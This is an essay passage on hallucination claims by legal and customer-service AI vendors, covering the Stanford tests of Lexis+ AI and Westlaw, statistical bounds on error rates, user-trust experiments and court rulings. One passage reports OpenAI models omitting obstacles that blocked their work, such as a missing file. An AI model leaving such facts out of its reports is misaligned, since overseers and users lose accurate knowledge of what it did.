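Magesh and colleagues call an answer hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and accurate if it is correct and grounded. They count refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete. In computer science, "grounded" usually means only that an answer matches the documents the search returned. Magesh and colleagues also require those documents to be the law that governs the question.

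The table gives the results as percentages. The last column leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of questions, but a complete answer from Ask Practical Law AI was more than twice as likely to mislead a lawyer. All three products hallucinated on fewer questions than GPT-4 did when it was given no documents. But when Magesh and colleagues compared only direct answers, those from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

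Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include a mistake. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, but with Lexis+ AI's own rate of errors per word, about 31 percent of them would have contained an error. Length may therefore explain some of the gap between 21 and 44 percent, but probably not all of it.

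In many of the published examples, the cited case is real but the answer misdescribes it. According to one Westlaw answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. The Nebraska court had not mentioned that decision. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land without telling the reader that the state's supreme court had struck it down in the case the answer cited. Another Westlaw answer presented a promise by the company behind the game *Second Life* as a ruling by the court.

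The products also tended to fail at different stages. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20 percent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, such as misreading a relevant passage, contributed to 28 percent for Lexis+ AI and 61 percent for Westlaw. (A hallucination could have several causes.) Better retrieval would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

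Westlaw's assistant sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a check meant to protect lawyers made the error harder to find, because it removed the citation but left the false statement.

### What LexisNexis meant by "linked"

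LexisNexis replied that it had promised something narrower than correct answers. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) describes the promise as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis' chief product officer, told LawSites that "linked" means the user can open the source through a hyperlink. If a citation has no link, the software could not match it to the company's data. This matching guarantees only that the cited document exists.

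An example from Magesh and colleagues shows that a citation can be "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's sense, because the case exists, and still be of little use. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision by a federal court in Virginia, probably because the search matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, Luther. It also implied that a Judge Ellis had written the opinion, which was actually by a Judge Brinkema. The decision was hardly notable either, since the court never published it and only one case outside the same dispute has cited it.

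They add that a tool could link every question to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling on school segregation, and still count as "hallucination-free". The term covers only whether the linked document exists, not whether the answer is right. That promise still has some value, because a lawyer who follows a link to a real case can read it and discover the mistake, which isn't possible with an invented case. The problem is the advertising, since few buyers would guess that the promise is so narrow.

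The study's hallucination rates count errors of every kind, so they don't show whether the narrow promise was kept. Magesh and colleagues do cite a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI cited cases from 2025, which may have broken the promise, but they don't say whether those citations had links.

Thomson Reuters had used "hallucination" in more than one sense. After saying "nearly zero" on the podcast, Dahn added that users would not often see a made-up case name or statute. Another executive had defined hallucinations in December 2023 as plausible responses that are "completely false". Under Dahn's definition, a product could make mistakes in a third of its answers and still almost never hallucinate. By August 2024, Dahn wanted to replace the word with "errors". *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) argues that customers care at least as much about real cases that are wrong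 for the question as about made-up ones.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches guides and templates written by the company's lawyers. Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong tool for researching case law. LawSites noted that Dahn's "nearly zero" had referred to the Westlaw assistant, which the study hadn't tested. The researchers replied that they had asked for access three times and that the company had refused.

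One of the study's example questions was why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, although she had joined the majority. Legal Dive reported that Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and described the case as a copyright dispute. Greg Lambert, who manages research services at a law firm, asked the Westlaw assistant the same question and got a correct answer.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and they ran all 202 questions on the Westlaw assistant in late May 2024. The objection was partly right. The Westlaw assistant answered about twice as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated about twice as often.

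In a reply to the updated study, Thomson Reuters reported about 90 percent accuracy in its own tests. Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn, who wrote the reply, suggested that the Stanford study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

Both sets of figures could be right. If one customer question in ten resembles the Stanford questions, and the product gets 33 percent of those and about 7 percent of the others wrong, its overall accuracy is 90 percent. Magesh and colleagues accept that their figures don't estimate the error rate in ordinary use, because only the vendors know what customers ask. They designed a hard test to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem, and unusual questions are acceptable for that purpose. The company's own figure also shows that retrieval hasn't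 solved the problem, because the product is still wrong one time in ten.

LexisNexis also said that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, though Pfeifer gave no figure. He pointed out that the company had released a new version in late April, after the tests. But LexisNexis also used the study in its marketing, advertising in its reply that its product gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product, meaning Ask Practical Law AI.

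The two sides also disagree about how harmful misgrounded answers are. Dahn considers the risk low, since a researcher who reads the cited case will notice that it doesn't support the statement. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because finding one means opening the source, understanding it and judging its authority. Dahn's argument depends on lawyers doing that work every time, and Dahn accepts that they would have to check every answer even at an error rate of 1 percent.

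### How the advertising changed

Damien Charlotin's 2026 review of vendors' marketing compares current web pages with archived copies. LexisNexis made the most visible change. It retitled its post *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* as *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024), and the post now calls the linked citations "verified and reliable" instead of "hallucination-free". The old claim remains in the page's web address and in a version for Australian readers. The company's reply to the Stanford study now uses "authority-backed" in some sentences and "hallucination-free" in others.

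Other vendors changed course too, or had been careful from the start:

- Thomson Reuters moved from avoiding hallucinations to reducing them, and asks users to verify everything.
- vLex replaced a passage headed "Safeguarding against hallucination" with the advice to trust but verify.
- CourtAid claimed in December 2023 to eliminate the potential for hallucination. The post is still online, but the company does not seem to have repeated the claim.
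- UnlikelyAI made "hallucination-free" its main selling point in mid-2025 and later dropped the phrase.
- Harvey apparently never made such a promise, and published figures on its hallucination rate in 2024.

Charlotin had expected to find more overclaiming. The review covers only written material on the web, and Charlotin suspects that sales staff and trainers were less cautious in person. The review also can't establish why a company edited a page, although the Stanford study made the old claims much harder to defend. LexisNexis (2025) has since told users to trust only linked citations and to verify each one before using it.

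Charlotin is scornful of people who still cite the Stanford rates against vendors in 2026, arguing that the study was already behind the technology when it came out and that both legal products and general models are now much better. Charlotin considers it just as foolish to believe that models no longer hallucinate. The objection to citing the Stanford rates is fair, since no vendor still sells the software that Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024. But Charlotin gives no newer error rates for the same products, so how much they have improved remains a matter of judgement.

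### A newer test without the market leaders

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested other products more recently for *VLAIR* (2025). In July 2025, it put 200 questions collected from law firms to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

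The legal products scored between 78 and 81 percent for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80 percent. The lawyers scored 71 percent, according to a press release by Alexi. The legal products did better than ChatGPT on their sources, scoring six points higher on average.

These percentages are shares of the available points, and Vals awarded up to three points per answer for accuracy. An answer got three if it was free of factual errors and had at most minor omissions, two if its errors or omissions were minor, one if they cast doubt on the whole answer, and none if it was wrong or missing. A product could score 80 percent by earning full marks on four fifths of its answers and nothing on the rest, or by earning full marks on two fifths and two points on each of the others. The score therefore doesn't show how many answers contained a false statement, and subtracting it from 100 doesn't give a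 figure comparable with the Stanford rates.

The test did find some of the weaknesses that Magesh and colleagues had described. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction. On one question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker", the lawyers recognised that it concerned the sale of securities and scored 100 percent. The AI products treated it as a real estate question, missed the right provisions of Californian law, or both, and scored between 3 and 80 percent. Vals discarded another question because the organisers had named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake, but three of the four AI products detected the error and answered under the right law.

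Neither Lexis+ AI nor Westlaw appears in Vals's results, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. Vals tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published scores will be better than those of the market as a whole. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

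### A rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for staff. Unlike the legal vendors, it advertised specific hallucination rates. According to Healthcare Dive, it claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent, which is the same figure.

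The attorney general of Texas investigated Pieces and announced a settlement with the company on 18 September 2024. According to the press release, at least four major hospitals in the state had been giving Pieces patient data in real time. The attorney general called the company's advertised metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived the hospitals. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on those products.

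Pieces denies wrongdoing and says its rate was accurate. It told the HIPAA Journal that the press release misrepresents the agreement, which is an "assurance of voluntary compliance" that expires after five years. It also says it paid no financial settlement. The press release doesn't include the state's own estimate of the error rate, so it doesn't establish how often the software was wrong, but it does raise the question of what evidence could support such a small number.

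### How many checks a small error rate requires

Suppose that each answer has the same probability p of containing an error, independently of the others. The chance that n answers in a row are free of errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, statisticians take as a 95 percent upper bound the value of p that would have made the run only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

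p ≈ 3/n

If a product had answered all 202 Stanford questions without an error, its true error rate on such questions could still have been as high as 1.5 percent. Customers had asked Westlaw's assistant more than 1.5 million questions by August 2024. A 1.5 percent error rate would have meant more than 22,500 faulty answers.

To support a rate below one in 100,000, the same formula requires about 300,000 checks that find no errors. If a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. If the clinician found one error, the number of checks required would rise to about 474,000.

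Refuting such a claim takes far less work. If severe errors occurred once in 100,000 summaries, a random sample of 202 would contain one only about 0.2 percent of the time, so a single confirmed error in that sample would be strong evidence that the advertised rate was too low. One genuine error in any sample, random or not, refutes a claim that a product never errs. The Stanford study could therefore refute a broad reading of "hallucination-free" with only 202 questions, although it left the rates uncertain. On similar questions, the hallucination rate could plausibly have been 12 to 23 percent for Lexis+ AI and 27 to 40 percent for Westlaw.

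Graders make mistakes as well. If they catch only a share s of the errors, a run without any detected errors gives

p ≈ 3/(s · n)

If graders catch only 80 percent of hallucinations, the bound for 202 answers rises from 1.5 to 1.9 percent. In the Stanford study, a fourth grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85 percent of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. The researchers also rechecked every answer they had marked as hallucinated and got nearly identical results. Grading errors are unlikely to account for their findings. Even if the researchers had wrongly flagged 5 percent of the sound answers and missed 10 percent of the faulty ones, the true hallucination rate for Lexis+ AI would have been about 14 percent.

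False alarms are a much bigger problem when the error rate is as low as the one Pieces advertised. At a rate of one severe error per 100,000 summaries, 300,000 summaries would contain about three. Graders who wrongly flagged one sound summary in 1,000 would add about 300 false alarms. Someone would have to recheck all the flagged summaries, more accurately than the first graders did, to determine whether there were three severe errors or thirty.

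The formula assumes that errors are independent, but many near-identical cases provide less evidence than the same number of different ones. Like the conformal guarantees, it also assumes that the tested questions resemble the ones users will ask. The dispute between Stanford and Thomson Reuters was largely about this second assumption. Magesh and colleagues ask vendors to be open about the mix of questions they receive. A vendor could reduce the uncertainty by publishing that mix with error rates for each type of question.

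Products can also change during testing. The responses from Lexis+ AI changed during the month that Magesh and colleagues tested it, and they couldn't tell whether LexisNexis had altered its own software or the underlying model. A vendor can also correct the errors that a published test reports without fixing their cause, so the researchers kept a random half of their questions private for future use.

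Every update that could affect the answers weakens the evidence from earlier checks. If a company changes its model every few months, it would need to repeat about 300,000 checks each time to keep advertising an error rate of one in 100,000 based on tests alone. The citation lookup in Lexis+ AI avoids this problem. If LexisNexis replaces the model, the software will still withhold the link from any case it can't find, as long as the lookup code and the database work.

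## What does the user's perspective require of the guarantee?

The lookup in Lexis+ AI protects a lawyer only if the lawyer notices that a citation has no link and knows what that means. LexisNexis has explained this to its customers, but a shop's customers get no such explanation before they ask its chatbot about a refund. They see one block of text and read all of it as statements of fact. Nothing on the screen shows that code copied "14 days" from the order system while the model invented the reason in the next sentence.

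An engineer may consider an error handled once the application shows a warning beside it or links to the right page. Whether that helps the user depends on how people respond to warnings and links, which several research teams have tested.

### Few people check the sources

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask ten questions. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants saw citations to pages that a web search had found for their answer, and others saw citations to pages picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

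Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five did. The effect was small. The average rating was 7.73 even without citations, and the published test statistics imply that the number of citations accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though by less than relevant ones.

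Participants could see a cited page's address by moving the mouse over the citation, and the software recorded that they did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10 percent. Ding and colleagues count this as checking, although someone who has seen an address hasn't read the page. When participants checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, which was not statistically different from the rating for answers without citations. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, but participants may also have checked because they already doubted the answer.

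Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Each participant read answers to nine searches, such as how often adults need vaccines. The wording came from Google's AI Overviews and was the same for everyone, so any difference in trust came from the presentation. One group saw the answers with references. For seven of the searches, the researchers sometimes replaced one reference with a broken, invalid or invented one. They did not change the references for the other two searches because Google's own were already hallucinated.

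References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. A bad reference among the good ones affected neither. The experiment shows that people rarely notice a single bad reference, but not that they would accept a list in which every reference was invented.

Sources help people who use them. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, summarised in *PaperTrail* (2026), sources that people could verify reduced their reliance on wrong answers, while explanations written by the model increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues report that participants who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still accepted some wrong ones.

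Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI chatbots at least once a month. Only 14 said that they always verify the answers, and 39 said that they never do. The rest check selectively, and about four in ten respondents said that high stakes prompt them to check. A provider therefore can't assume that every user follows a link. If the chatbot displays "30 days" next to a link to a page that gives 14 days, most customers will probably believe the wrong number.

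### How people read hedges

In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested what happens when a model's answer opens with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". According to Warren and colleagues, such phrases changed how far people relied on the answers, but the result was highly sensitive to the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives an idea of the range. It lists how often people relied on an answer that followed each of several dozen phrases, including these:

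| Wording before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. The gap between 52 and 68 percent could therefore be chance, but the gap between 4 and 96 percent is too large for that. "I'm fairly sure" expresses some doubt, yet people relied on it as often as on a phrase that expresses none. A definition that exempts every hedged answer would therefore exempt many answers that people act on.

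Numbers avoid some of this vagueness, but people interpret them differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users about a chatbot that shows its confidence as a percentage. Some took 85 percent to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so users didn't need to check it.

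They then tested such labels on 5,151 people. Each person saw one exchange with a chatbot about gardening, mathematics or medicine, in which the answer was either right or wrong. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, a combination of these or nothing. The labels slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Several interviewees had instead expected a low-confidence label to soften their disappointment if the answer was wrong.

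Marking individual passages has produced mixed results. When Li and Aral highlighted doubtful statements in orange, trust in the whole answer fell. Trust fell less when they also highlighted well-supported statements in green. They conclude that marking high confidence lowers trust too, but they tested no version with only green highlighting, so the orange may have caused the whole drop.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often and didn't help them find its errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks. By contrast, *PaperTrail* describes an earlier experiment in which word-level marks reduced reliance on wrong answers, and in which a simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen could also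 be effective. But the marks often slowed users down and didn't reliably help them tell good answers from bad. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a similar result for several kinds of intervention.

### Does a flagged error still reach the user?

Răduță and colleagues would accept an application that displays errors as long as it marks them. By that standard, displaying the error "sixteen weeks" with a warning is a success. The experiments suggest that whether it succeeds depends on the warning.

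Suppose an application displays 1,000 wrong answers and hedges every one, and its users behave like the people in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They will act on about 40 of those answers if the hedge is "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and about 520 if it is "I'm pretty sure it's". The engineer's log contains no unmarked errors in either case.

If the application also puts the stronger hedge on 9,000 correct answers, about 8,640 users will disregard correct information. The application will be no more useful to them than if it had declined to answer. A provider therefore has to measure how many correct answers carry a warning and how many users heed it.

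A provider that hasn't measured these things should count a flagged error as an error that reached the user.

The application can often avoid the problem by changing the statement. "You get sixteen weeks (unconfirmed)" is false for the employee in the first year of service. "The 2023 handbook gave everyone sixteen weeks, and I can't find a newer one" is true if the search found nothing newer. The employee learns what the document says, how old it is and what is missing. Ordinary code can check most of the second statement against the company's records of the handbook's date and the search results.

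### Misleading silence

An answer can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose a customer has bought a lamp and a coat and asks the shop's chatbot, "Can I still return anything?" The application loads the order record for the lamp but fails to load the one for the coat. The chatbot answers, "You can return the lamp until 19 December." That is true, and the lamp's record supports it. But the customer will probably conclude that it is too late to return the coat, and may keep it when the shop would have taken it back.

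OpenAI found a similar fault in its own models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests these models failed more often than an earlier model to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

Neither the definition by Liu and colleagues nor the stricter rule can catch this kind of fault, because both judge only the claims C(y) that the user can see. A guarantee needs a separate condition for omissions. If R(x) is the set of statements that an answer to question x must include, the answer fails when

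there is a statement r in R(x) that is not in C(y).

Someone has to decide what belongs in R(x), and no list can include everything that might matter to a reader. But ordinary code can supply two important kinds of entry. When a record fails to load, the software receives an error, so code can add "I couldn't read one of your two orders" without involving the model. And if the order system stores a condition with the refund period, such as that the item must be unopened, code can display the two together. The model may still mention or omit conditions that nobody stored, and the provider can only estimate how often it omits them by having people read samples of its answers.

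### How courts have treated the reader

Three rulings have dealt with what a reader may expect from a chatbot or an AI-generated summary. They come from different countries and apply different laws, so they don't establish a single rule.

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page stating that the airline doesn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the refund. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

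In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website.

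Air Canada also pointed to the link. The tribunal replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or how they could know which part was right. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model, but the tribunal didn't need to know that to reach its decision.

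In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court in the American state of Georgia was less sympathetic. Journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights, and it produced a false allegation that radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

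Georgia defamation law requires a statement that people could reasonably understand as describing actual facts. The court's first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have understood the output that way, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Riehl had seen OpenAI's repeated disclaimers. An account by the think tank AEI adds that ChatGPT had earlier told him it couldn't open the link to the complaint and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the allegation was false and never published it, according to the ABA Journal. The other grounds were that Walters hadn't shown the required fault by OpenAI or a right to damages.

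The ruling gives some support to the view that a flagged error does no harm, but Riehl had more than a general disclaimer to warn him. The replies about the link and the missing period applied to this specific task, and he knew enough about chatbots and the foundation behind the lawsuit to be suspicious. Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board. A shop's customer has none of these advantages. A company that advertises its product as hallucination-free would also find it harder to argue that readers should have expected errors.

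The Munich Regional Court I in Germany took a stricter view of the provider. On 28 May 2026 it issued a temporary injunction barring Google from repeating claims in its AI Overviews that connected two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, with fines of up to 250,000 euros per violation. According to The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words*, none of the linked sources made that connection, and the software had confused the publishers with companies that were dubious.

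German law has long limited the liability of search engines because they only point to other people's pages. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the overviews use their own words, they contain claims that appear in no source, and the victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The court also rejected Google's argument that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google announced an appeal and said the ruling was not yet final, according to Security Management.

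The Canadian and German decisions fit the experiments well, since both providers relied on the possibility that readers would follow a link, and most readers don't. The Georgia decision also fits the experiments, since warnings can work when they are specific and the reader understands them. None of the three decisions depended on a technical definition of hallucination.

### When the user has to pay

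Courts treat lawyers differently, because a lawyer who signs a document is responsible for what it contains. Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023, is typical of the early entries. Two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm 5,000 dollars.

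Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November the total had reached 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Recent figures may still rise as more decisions are found.

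These numbers aren't an error rate, because the database leaves out fake citations that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI without problems. Charlotin thinks the total is small, all things considered.

The database does show who faces the consequences. In October 2026, the legal software company Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases. The person responsible was representing themselves in 885 of them and was a lawyer in 587. For most of the lawyers' cases the database doesn't identify the software, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers. In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, the assistant whose original maker had promised that it "does not make up facts". The court said that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies. Among the cases with a recorded amount of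 money, the median is 3,000 dollars.

A lawyer who believed the advertising therefore still has to answer to the court. Unless the vendor has agreed to compensate its customers, it loses little when its promise turns out to be wrong.

### The parts of a guarantee

For users to be able to rely on a guarantee, it has to settle eight things: which questions it covers, what the answers must agree with and as of when, which claims count, how to treat claims that nobody can decide, how to treat omissions, how often errors may occur, how many questions the application will answer, and what the user gets when it fails. For the shop whose help page gives 30 days and whose order system applies 14, it could read as follows:

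> This guarantee covers the question "Until when can I return this item for a refund?" for any order from our website, once you have picked the order from your list. The correct answer is the one in the order system at the time shown beside the chatbot's answer, even if our help pages differ. The guarantee applies to every statement about refunds that the chatbot displays, with or without a warning or a link. A statement is an error if neither the order system nor a current shop document supports it, even if nobody can show that it is false. It is also an error to leave out a condition that the order system attaches to your refund, or to fail to mention that a record didn't load. The date always matches the order system, because a program copies it. At most one displayed answer in 200 contains any other error. We check a random sample every quarter and publish the result. The chatbot answers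 at least 80 percent of these questions, and our staff answer the rest within one working day. If an answer contains an error, or if our own record was wrong, we apply the displayed date or the correct one, whichever is better for you. We also pay for any other loss you suffered by reasonably relying on the answer.

The bare phrase "hallucination-free" settles none of this. For each part, a vendor could find a reading of the phrase that it has honoured and that leaves the customer worse off:

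| Part | What could happen under "hallucination-free" |
|---|---|
| Scope | The vendor tested only questions about opening hours |
| Reference and date | The chatbot repeats "30 days" from the outdated help page |
| Claims that count | Only linked citations count, so a wrong period without a link passes |
| Undecided claims | An invented reason passes because no record contradicts it |
| Omissions | The chatbot leaves out that the item must be unopened |
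| Error bound | The vendor found no errors in 100 answers, which is compatible with a rate of 3 percent |
| Coverage | The chatbot sends nine customers in ten to a telephone line |
| Remedy | The customer gets an apology |

Some of the clauses affect how the shop has to build the chatbot. Customers pick the order, so the model never has to infer which purchase they mean, and code can look up the date. Clause 4 may lead the shop to display only approved sentences instead of the model's own explanations.

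The one-in-200 limit in clause 6 applies only to displayed answers. By the 3/n rule, the shop needs about 600 randomly chosen answers without an error to support it. Clause 7 prevents the shop from meeting the limit by answering only the easiest questions.

Clause 8 also covers errors by employees, such as typing 41 into the order system instead of 14. The shop bears the loss because it made the mistake and can prevent the next one, and this gives it a reason to keep its records accurate. If the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month and one in 200 is wrong, up to 50 customers a month may have a claim. At an average of 40 dollars each, the shop would owe up to 2,000 dollars a month, which it can compare with the price of better checks.

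The guarantee binds the shop because the customer deals with the shop. Similarly, the airline in *Moffatt* had to pay regardless of who made its chatbot. A shop that buys its chatbot from a vendor therefore needs the vendor to accept matching terms, or the shop will bear all the risk of software that it can't inspect.

Few customers will read eight clauses before they return a lamp, so the shop could show the guaranteed part in a separate box on the screen: "Return by 19 December. From your order record at 10:42. We will honour this date." Text outside the box would not state this promise, but customers may trust it more because of the box, just as Li and Aral's participants trusted text more when it had references beside it. This is another reason for clause 3 to cover everything the chatbot displays about refunds. The shop should also test whether real customers understand the box before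 relying on it.
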